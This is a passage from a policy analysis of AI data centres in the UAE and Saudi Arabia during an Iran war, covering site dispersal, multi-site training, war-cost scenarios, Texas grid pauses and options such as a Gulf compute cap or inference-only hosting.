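Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first strikes. According to the September Reuters report, the first gigawatt will stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack, and the other four will probably be spread around the country. Some buildings may be underground, and any mountain sites would hold the most sensitive data, including data the military uses.

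The other measures under discussion are missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 said that work on the project was progressing as planned and that its details were under "continuous review". Both accounts could be true, since only the first phase is known to be under construction.

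The main benefit of spreading the sites out is that one successful attack destroys less. Suppose that a war gives each site a 20 per cent chance of destruction, independently of the others. With a single campus, Abu Dhabi has a 20 per cent chance of losing all 5 GW. With twenty sites of 250 MW, it should expect to lose four of them. The average loss is 1 GW in both cases, but the chance of losing everything is now practically zero. The chance of losing at least one site, however, is:

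1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

Dispersing data centres replaces a modest risk of total loss with near-certain partial damage. The risks to the sites would not be independent in a real war, because the same attacker could target them all. Amazon had spread its machines across several zones in Bahrain and still lost the whole region. Twenty sites would also need twenty sets of short-range defences, or some would be undefended.

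The Iranian news agency Mehr objects that nobody can move existing data centres. Stargate UAE will be the largest single target for years, whatever happens to the other 4 GW.

### Training across several sites

Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, as The National points out, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In the usual method each chip works on its own portion of the data. After every step, all the chips combine their corrections to the model's weights, and none can start the next step until the combined result arrives. Links inside a cluster are extremely fast. Between sites, the corrections have to travel over long-distance fibre:

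waiting time = size of the corrections ÷ speed of the link

If a model has a trillion weights and the correction to each takes two bytes, each site must send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, after every step. Sending this takes 16 seconds at one terabit per second. If the computing for each step takes 20 seconds (an illustrative figure), the chips are idle 44 per cent of the time. Ten times as much fibre would cut the idle time to about 7 per cent. Distance adds little delay in a country as small as the UAE, because light covers 200 kilometres of fibre in about a millisecond.

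American companies already train this way. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for joint training. Sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before combining its results with the others'. It matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though only on models with up to 400 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Splitting the campus would make training more expensive and complicated but would not prevent it.

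A ruler who wanted to train a leading model would have to link his sites. At the rates used earlier, a single 250 MW cluster of newer chips could repeat Grok 4's final training run in about 26 days, but would need two to four years for a leading model's final run in early 2028. With all twenty sites linked, the loss of any one would interrupt the run until engineers restarted it from a saved copy on the remaining machines. Engineers routinely do this after a chip fails, but it would be much harder during an air raid that had also cut the fibre.

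A ruler who only wanted to run models would lose very little by spreading the hardware across many sites. A single server or cabinet can usually answer a question by itself, so sites with their own copies of the weights don't need to communicate. If one site went down, the others could take over its users, though answers would be slower.

Foreign customers would still need undersea cables to reach the data centres. Știrile ProTV reports that six cable systems pass through the Strait of Hormuz and that Iranian officials have threatened them too. The UAE also has cable landings outside the Gulf, and most Saudi traffic goes through the Red Sea. A ruler could monitor his own subjects without undersea cables, and one small hall inside a mountain could hold enough chips to do it.

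### Two war scenarios from Carnegie

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to estimate what the war could do to the value of a typical 100 MW data centre in the UAE over its lifetime:

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | Six months | One year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a yearly share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
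| Value compared with a US site | About 3.5% higher | About 1.7% lower | About 7.8% lower, sixth of ten countries |

These estimates are highly uncertain. In a separate calculation, an 18-month delay with no other costs puts the UAE fourth. The prolonged scenario has a shorter delay but a worse result, so more expensive insurance and construction must matter about as much as several more months of delay.

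The assumed cost of insurance may be too low. One estimate in the paper put war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million per $100 million of cover after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. An operator who insured a whole site at that rate every year would pay five times what even the prolonged scenario assumes.

The evidence on delays is more encouraging for the UAE. The first 200 MW slipped from the third quarter to the end of 2026, a delay closer to the short scenario, although the conflict has lasted nine months. Companies have not abandoned the region either. In September, Microsoft promised more than $10 billion for AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese state-run outlet. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran failed to achieve what it wanted from the strikes.

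Lower returns matter most to private investors. State-owned companies can keep building for prestige or security, so a long war could leave the Gulf with less compute but a larger share of it under the rulers' control.

### Whether exposure restrains the rulers

On an optimistic reading of the war, data centres exposed to attack give the rulers of the UAE and Saudi Arabia a reason to stay close to Washington. Both countries rely heavily on American Patriot and THAAD systems to shoot down missiles. Each interceptor can be used only once, so a country under heavy attack may need more within weeks, whereas it could manage without new AI chips for a year or two. A war might tempt a ruler to seize machines for a use that their American operator refused, but doing so could lose him American air defence when he needed it most.

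This is a strong but incomplete restraint. The United States doesn't always protect Gulf rulers when they need it. In September 2019 drones and missiles knocked out about half of Saudi oil production. The United States blamed Iran and sent more air defences but did not retaliate militarily, and in 2021 it removed Patriot batteries from the kingdom. Both states have also looked elsewhere for protection. They have ordered South Korean air defence systems, and in September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan. Neither South Korea nor Pakistan could replace the United States soon.

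Ties to the United States also attract attacks. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes Gulf governments asking whether alignment with Washington caused the threat instead of protecting them from it. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for turning the data centres into dual-use sites that also serve the US military. Gulf rulers might therefore conclude that their data centres would be safer without American tenants. Removing those tenants would be risky for Abu Dhabi, because its own airstrikes on Iran have given Tehran another reason to attack.

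Iran gains some leverage over the Gulf rulers as well, who are far from being independent AI powers while their largest data centres are within range of its drones. Andreas Krieg, a security specialist at King's College London quoted by Huanqiu, thinks Rezaei's threat was also meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha talk Washington out of another attack.

On a pessimistic reading, the war will leave behind hardened sites, guarded by the ruler's own forces, that outsiders find harder to inspect or disable. This is an inference from the reported plans, since nobody has published designs or inspection rules for the new sites. Analysts can use satellite images to count buildings and rooftop cooling units on an open campus, but they cannot see inside a mountain. American officials would depend more on the ruler's permission to enter, and he would have a good excuse to refuse if the site held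 military data.

Bombing a mountain site would also be difficult. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and experts disagreed afterwards about the damage. An American attack on an Emirati data centre is hard to imagine while American troops are stationed in the country. The United States could more realistically stop selling chips or require them to contain renewable licences, and building inside a mountain would not protect a data centre against either measure.

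Large sites would be hard to hide even underground, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. A 250 MW hall would need big power lines and cooling equipment outside. A hall of 6 to 20 MW would be much easier to conceal and would be enough for the surveillance systems described earlier.

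## Where else the data centres could go, and limits on the Gulf's share

The war has made the Gulf a more dangerous place to build, but companies are still building there. Stopping or limiting them would help only if the chips could go somewhere better, so it matters why the companies chose the Gulf and what they would lose by leaving.

### What a builder gains in the Gulf

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the value of the same hypothetical 100 MW data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assumed it would use Nvidia's GB200 chips, added up twelve years of revenue, and subtracted the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and tax. They then added a final value for the business of eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The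 total for the United States is roughly $10 billion.

The result depends on some debatable assumptions. An hour on one chip sells for $10 at first, and the price falls as newer chips appear. The chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. Revenue is the same in every country. Future money is discounted by 6 per cent a year, after inflation. For each country, the model averages the case where the site runs on its own gas turbines until the grid connection arrives and the case where it waits for the grid.

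Speed matters most in this model. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million) or the loss of typical state tax breaks ($338 million). Computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the upfront spending and costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. A one-line sum gives almost the same cost of delay, because a late opening pushes the whole stream of profit back by a year:

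$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

The main finding therefore follows almost entirely from the 6 per cent discount rate. That rate doesn't seem to account for what an AI developer may fear most, that a rival with an extra year of computing will train better models.

The estimated time from announcement or the start of construction to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is the average of 18 months with on-site power and 30 months on the grid. Outside the United States, the estimates rest on few projects, and the paper rates confidence in them as moderate to low. The UAE estimate seems about right, judging by Stargate UAE. If its first 200 MW opens at the end of 2026, it will have taken about 19 months from the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, despite the war. The fastest American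 sites have been at least as quick. An Amazon site in Indiana had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months.

Before the war, all this gave the UAE an advantage of only about 3.5 per cent over the United States, or roughly $350 million per site. A two-month head start is worth about $100 million by the calculation above, so most of the advantage presumably comes from tax and other costs. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 per cent, so an American site could erase that advantage by earning just 2 per cent more than an Emirati one.

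GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares only the UAE and the United States and finds that total costs are similar. It estimates that energy costs less in the United States, which is surprising given the UAE's oil. The study did not model how long a grid connection takes, which the Carnegie paper considers decisive. It suggests that companies may be drawn to the UAE by subsidies, by the other business that an investment brings, or by a wish to hedge against delays at home. OpenAI's agreements with Abu Dhabi's state bodies fit the second explanation well.

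Neither study covers Saudi Arabia. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, writing for the Saudi research centre KAPSARC, think the kingdom could become a regional hub for AI computing. They find that most of the cost savings come from keeping a data centre steadily busy, so Humain's success may depend more on finding customers than on cheap power.

### The queue in Texas

Moving a Gulf project to America would cost little if an American site were ready at the same time, but that has become harder to count on. Texas was one of the easiest states to build in until 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they finished an audit. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what developers must disclose, including their finances, water use and controlling owners.

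In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. That second pause ended in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, is due to report on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss its findings a week later. If they lifted the grid pause then, it would have lasted four and a half months and cost the owner of each otherwise ready 100 MW site about $200 million.

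Texas's pause on data centre approvals may last longer. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Abbott in the election on 3 November, had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. A one-year delay across the country would move the United States from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

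Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, notes that the order exempts sites that supply their own power and those outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. The exemption for on-site power may help only some projects, because GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), about 300 large data centres could face delays. New York also has a statewide moratorium, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new sites.

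Developers' requests to connect to the Texas grid totalled 474 GW in August, more than five times the grid's record demand, though most of this capacity will never be built. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, provisionally put 66.4 GW in its top category and excluded 302 GW from its first group study. The UAE and Saudi Arabia plan 8 GW, about an eighth of the amount in that top category.

Whether America could absorb the Gulf's chips depends on whether chips or electricity is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, as Europe 2031 argues, every chip withheld from Abu Dhabi will be used elsewhere, and the world will lose no computing capacity. If electricity is scarcer, some chips would go unused, and a Gulf site would add capacity that nobody else could. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is his company's biggest problem. But the Gulf could not solve a worldwide electricity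 shortage. Running 100 GW of AI data centres for a year would take about 880 terawatt-hours, and all the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 in 2023.

### Four places for the next gigawatts

Washington has at least four options for the capacity that nobody has started building. The table compares how each option affects the critics' five premises.

| | Gulf share of world compute | Host's control of the machines | What control would bring | Who is accountable | Conditions over time |
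|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build mainly in the United States | About 0.5% in 2030 if only the firmest Gulf projects finish | Fewer machines within the rulers' reach | Enough for surveillance at home, little else | American officials, to voters and courts | Fewer chips depend on them |
| Spread among democracies | The same | Elected hosts get some control, which courts can limit | The same for Gulf rulers | Several elected governments | Agreements between allies |
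| Build in the Gulf, with a cap and staged deliveries | Fixed by the cap | Unchanged | A smaller prize | Nobody outside the ruling families | The next delivery gives a reason to comply |
| Build in the Gulf for inference only | Unchanged | Unchanged | At most a copy of a released model | Nobody outside the ruling families | A ban on training is hard to check |

The first two measures would reduce what the Gulf's rulers host, while the other two would allow the hosting but are meant to make it less dangerous. None of the four would make the rulers more accountable or stop them from watching their own residents. That surveillance takes only a few thousand chips.

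Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer the second option, in the form of a loose network led by the United States. Members would speed up reviews of each other's investments and share safety research, and American export rules would favour them. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect less local opposition if no single country has to host all the data centres.

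This plan's weakness is that many of its members build slowly. In June 2025, as OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips, the European Commission collected 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its own large AI sites. A year later nobody had started construction on any of them. Opening a site in Britain a year later than in the UAE would cost about $550 million per 100 MW if the American figure applies there, or $22 billion for the unbuilt 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. Finland, Canada and India are closer rivals to the UAE. The coalition looks much cheaper in the paper's scenario of a prolonged war, in which five of the ten countries beat the UAE.

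Gulf investors could still fund data centres built in democracies. France and the UAE are planning a joint AI data centre in France worth more than $30 billion, with backing from the Emirati investor MGX. MGX would have to obey French courts there, whereas American companies in Abu Dhabi depend on the goodwill of Emirati officials.

### How a cap could work

The abandoned Diffusion Rule is the nearest thing to a precedent for limiting the Gulf's share. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it required the large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States and let them put no more than 7 per cent in the UAE. Companies based in countries such as the UAE faced a fixed limit instead, which Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts at up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years for those that met strict security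 standards.

The 7 per cent limit applied to each company separately, so it was much looser than it looks. If the five American companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute had each put 7 per cent of theirs in the UAE, the country would have hosted 5 per cent of the world total, nearly twice what the whole Gulf plan would amount to in 2030.

A cap on the country itself would count every AI chip on its territory, whoever owns it. Suppose Washington limited the UAE to 1 per cent of world AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, and calculated each year's deliveries as:

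new chips allowed = 1% × world total at the start of the year − chips already in the country

Using last year's total avoids disputes over forecasts. The Commerce Department could require sales figures from Nvidia and AMD and estimate those of Chinese chipmakers. The example below assumes that the world total triples to 60 million in 2026, grows 2.5 times in 2027 and doubles in 2028. It starts with only the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, although a real count would include every other AI chip in the country.

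| Year | World total at start | Ceiling for the UAE | Already installed | New chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60 million | 600,000 | 253,000 | 347,000 |
| 2028 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| 2029 | 300 million | 3 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

At its full one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have about two million H100-equivalents. That would exceed a 1 per cent cap in 2028 but not in 2029, so the cap would delay the project by about a year without stopping it.

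A limit on the Gulf's share would not restrict the size of its largest site, which matters more for training a frontier model. That would require a second limit, for example that no Gulf cluster may exceed a quarter of the capacity of the largest American one. With Colossus 2 at 1.2 GW, the limit would be 300 MW, which would allow Khazna's planned clusters of up to 250 MW but not a single gigawatt site.

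Splitting each year's allowance into quarterly batches would give the host a regular reason to comply. The 2027 allowance would arrive in four batches of about 87,000 chips, each conditional on an inspection, so a ruler who seized a site in April would forfeit most of that year's supply. A cap that rises with the world total would also keep future deliveries coming, whereas a fixed quota eventually runs out and leaves the supplier with only replacements to withhold.

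Texas offers a small example of this kind of pressure working. State regulators asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and 28 replied. Once grid connections depended on the answers, 93 per cent of 465 projects responded to ERCOT, the state's main grid operator.

Several things could defeat the cap, most likely a change in American policy. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule after only four months, just before companies had to comply with it on 15 May 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). A new cap would also have to replace the July 2026 rule, which lets approved Emirati buyers import any number of chips. Nvidia and the hyperscalers would lobby against the cap. A law or treaty would last longer than a regulation but would be much harder to pass.

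The other weakness of a cap is that it is hard to decide what to count. A cap in gigawatts would allow more computing with every new generation of chips. A cap on the UAE alone would push orders to Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and a cap on territory would not cover machines that Gulf companies own in Africa or Europe. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that chips increasingly reach China through third countries, and a capped buyer could use the same routes. Washington can't ration Huawei's chips, but it could count them towards the cap, so that buying Chinese chips would reduce how many American chips a buyer was allowed.

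### Serving models without training them

The fourth option would let Gulf sites run models for users but keep frontier training, and the most valuable weights, in other countries. Keeping those weights abroad is difficult because a site that serves the newest model must hold a copy of its weights. Unreleased versions, the training software and the records of failed experiments can still stay abroad.

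A stricter version would allow only older models in the Gulf. Because open-weight models lag by four months, a ruler who seized a model that had been out for six months would usually gain nothing he couldn't download. Requests for the newest model could go to a data centre in Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the time a request takes to travel makes little difference to most uses of AI today, though it may matter more for robots and live translation. The restriction would disadvantage Gulf customers, such as ADNOC, if they wanted to run the best model on local machines.

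Such a policy could build on the Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. But a compute threshold can miss capable models. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 was well above the threshold, while GPT-5, which was at least as capable, was below it. A rule based on a model's age or test results would work better.

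Checking the ban on training would be difficult too. The same chips are used for training and running models, and in some of the most important training a model produces huge numbers of answers for a program to grade, which looks a lot like ordinary use. The operator would know the difference, but an inspector who visited twice a year might not. A ruler who seized the data centres could ignore the ban, but would still be short of researchers.

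### If the Gulf buys from China instead

For now, China couldn't supply gigawatt-scale sites in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 per cent of America's. Officials who favour selling to the Gulf often warn that its rulers would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. This warning is more convincing for small orders, such as the chips for a surveillance system, and it may become more convincing in the 2030s.

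The argument that limits would push the Gulf towards Chinese chips applies much more to an outright ban than to a cap. A ruler who can buy 347,000 H100-equivalents in a year from America has little reason to risk that supply for fewer, weaker chips. Amodei doubts that selling American chips to China can keep it dependent on them, because China is determined to build its own chip industry regardless. Keeping the UAE and Saudi Arabia dependent is more realistic, because they have no such industry.

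### Too much power in America

A more troubling objection is that data centres not built in the Gulf would usually be built in the United States, which already dominates AI computing. Amodei considers democracies that lead in AI a greater danger than states like those in the Gulf. He points out that the law was not written with AI in mind. For example, the American government could probably record conversations in public places without breaking the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He wants new laws against such uses, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and suggests that branches other than the executive should help oversee autonomous weapons.

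His concern is justified, but building in the Gulf would barely address it, because a president who wanted to misuse AI would still have enough computing power. If the world has 300 GW in 2030 and America hosts 75 per cent of it, moving all 8 GW planned for the Gulf to America would raise its share to just under 78 per cent. In either place, the same American companies would run many of the machines, and Washington would decide who got the chips.

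The two kinds of host also differ in what their residents can do about data centres. In Texas, public anger about data centres pushed a governor into a pause, and voters then replaced him with a critic who had called the pause too little, too late. It isn't clear how much data centres mattered to the result. The political pressure that delays American sites also acts as a check on the people who build them, and companies avoid it in the Gulf partly because residents there have no vote on the matter.

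### One centre of AI power or several

Some people would still prefer several centres of AI power to one. If only one country had powerful AI, nobody could resist a bad government there, because, as Amodei argues, defending against AI-designed weapons takes comparably powerful AI. Smaller countries would also benefit from having several, because a government that can rent computing from three suppliers is harder to threaten than one with a single supplier.

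The Gulf would add little to such a balance of power. With 1 to 3 per cent of world compute, all of it on American chips, it could not hold back either the United States or China. To do that, it would need its own chips and frontier models, but having them would end the dependence on foreigners that is now the main outside restraint on its rulers.

Even a successful balance of power might not protect people from their own governments. Amodei warns of rival autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no bloc can defeat the others but each can suppress its own population. The Gulf states could gain that power over their own populations long before they mattered in any international balance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a closer race tempts democracies to cut corners on safety, which is an argument against creating more serious competitors of any kind.

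The case for having several centres of AI power is stronger if the others are democracies, where courts and elections might limit abuse at home. But spreading American data centres across Canada, Finland and India would not be enough to create other centres of power. The chips and most of the models would still be American, so these countries would have more say over what happened on their territory but could not replace the United States if it turned hostile. To do that, they would need their own frontier developers and a supply of chips that the United States could not stop.
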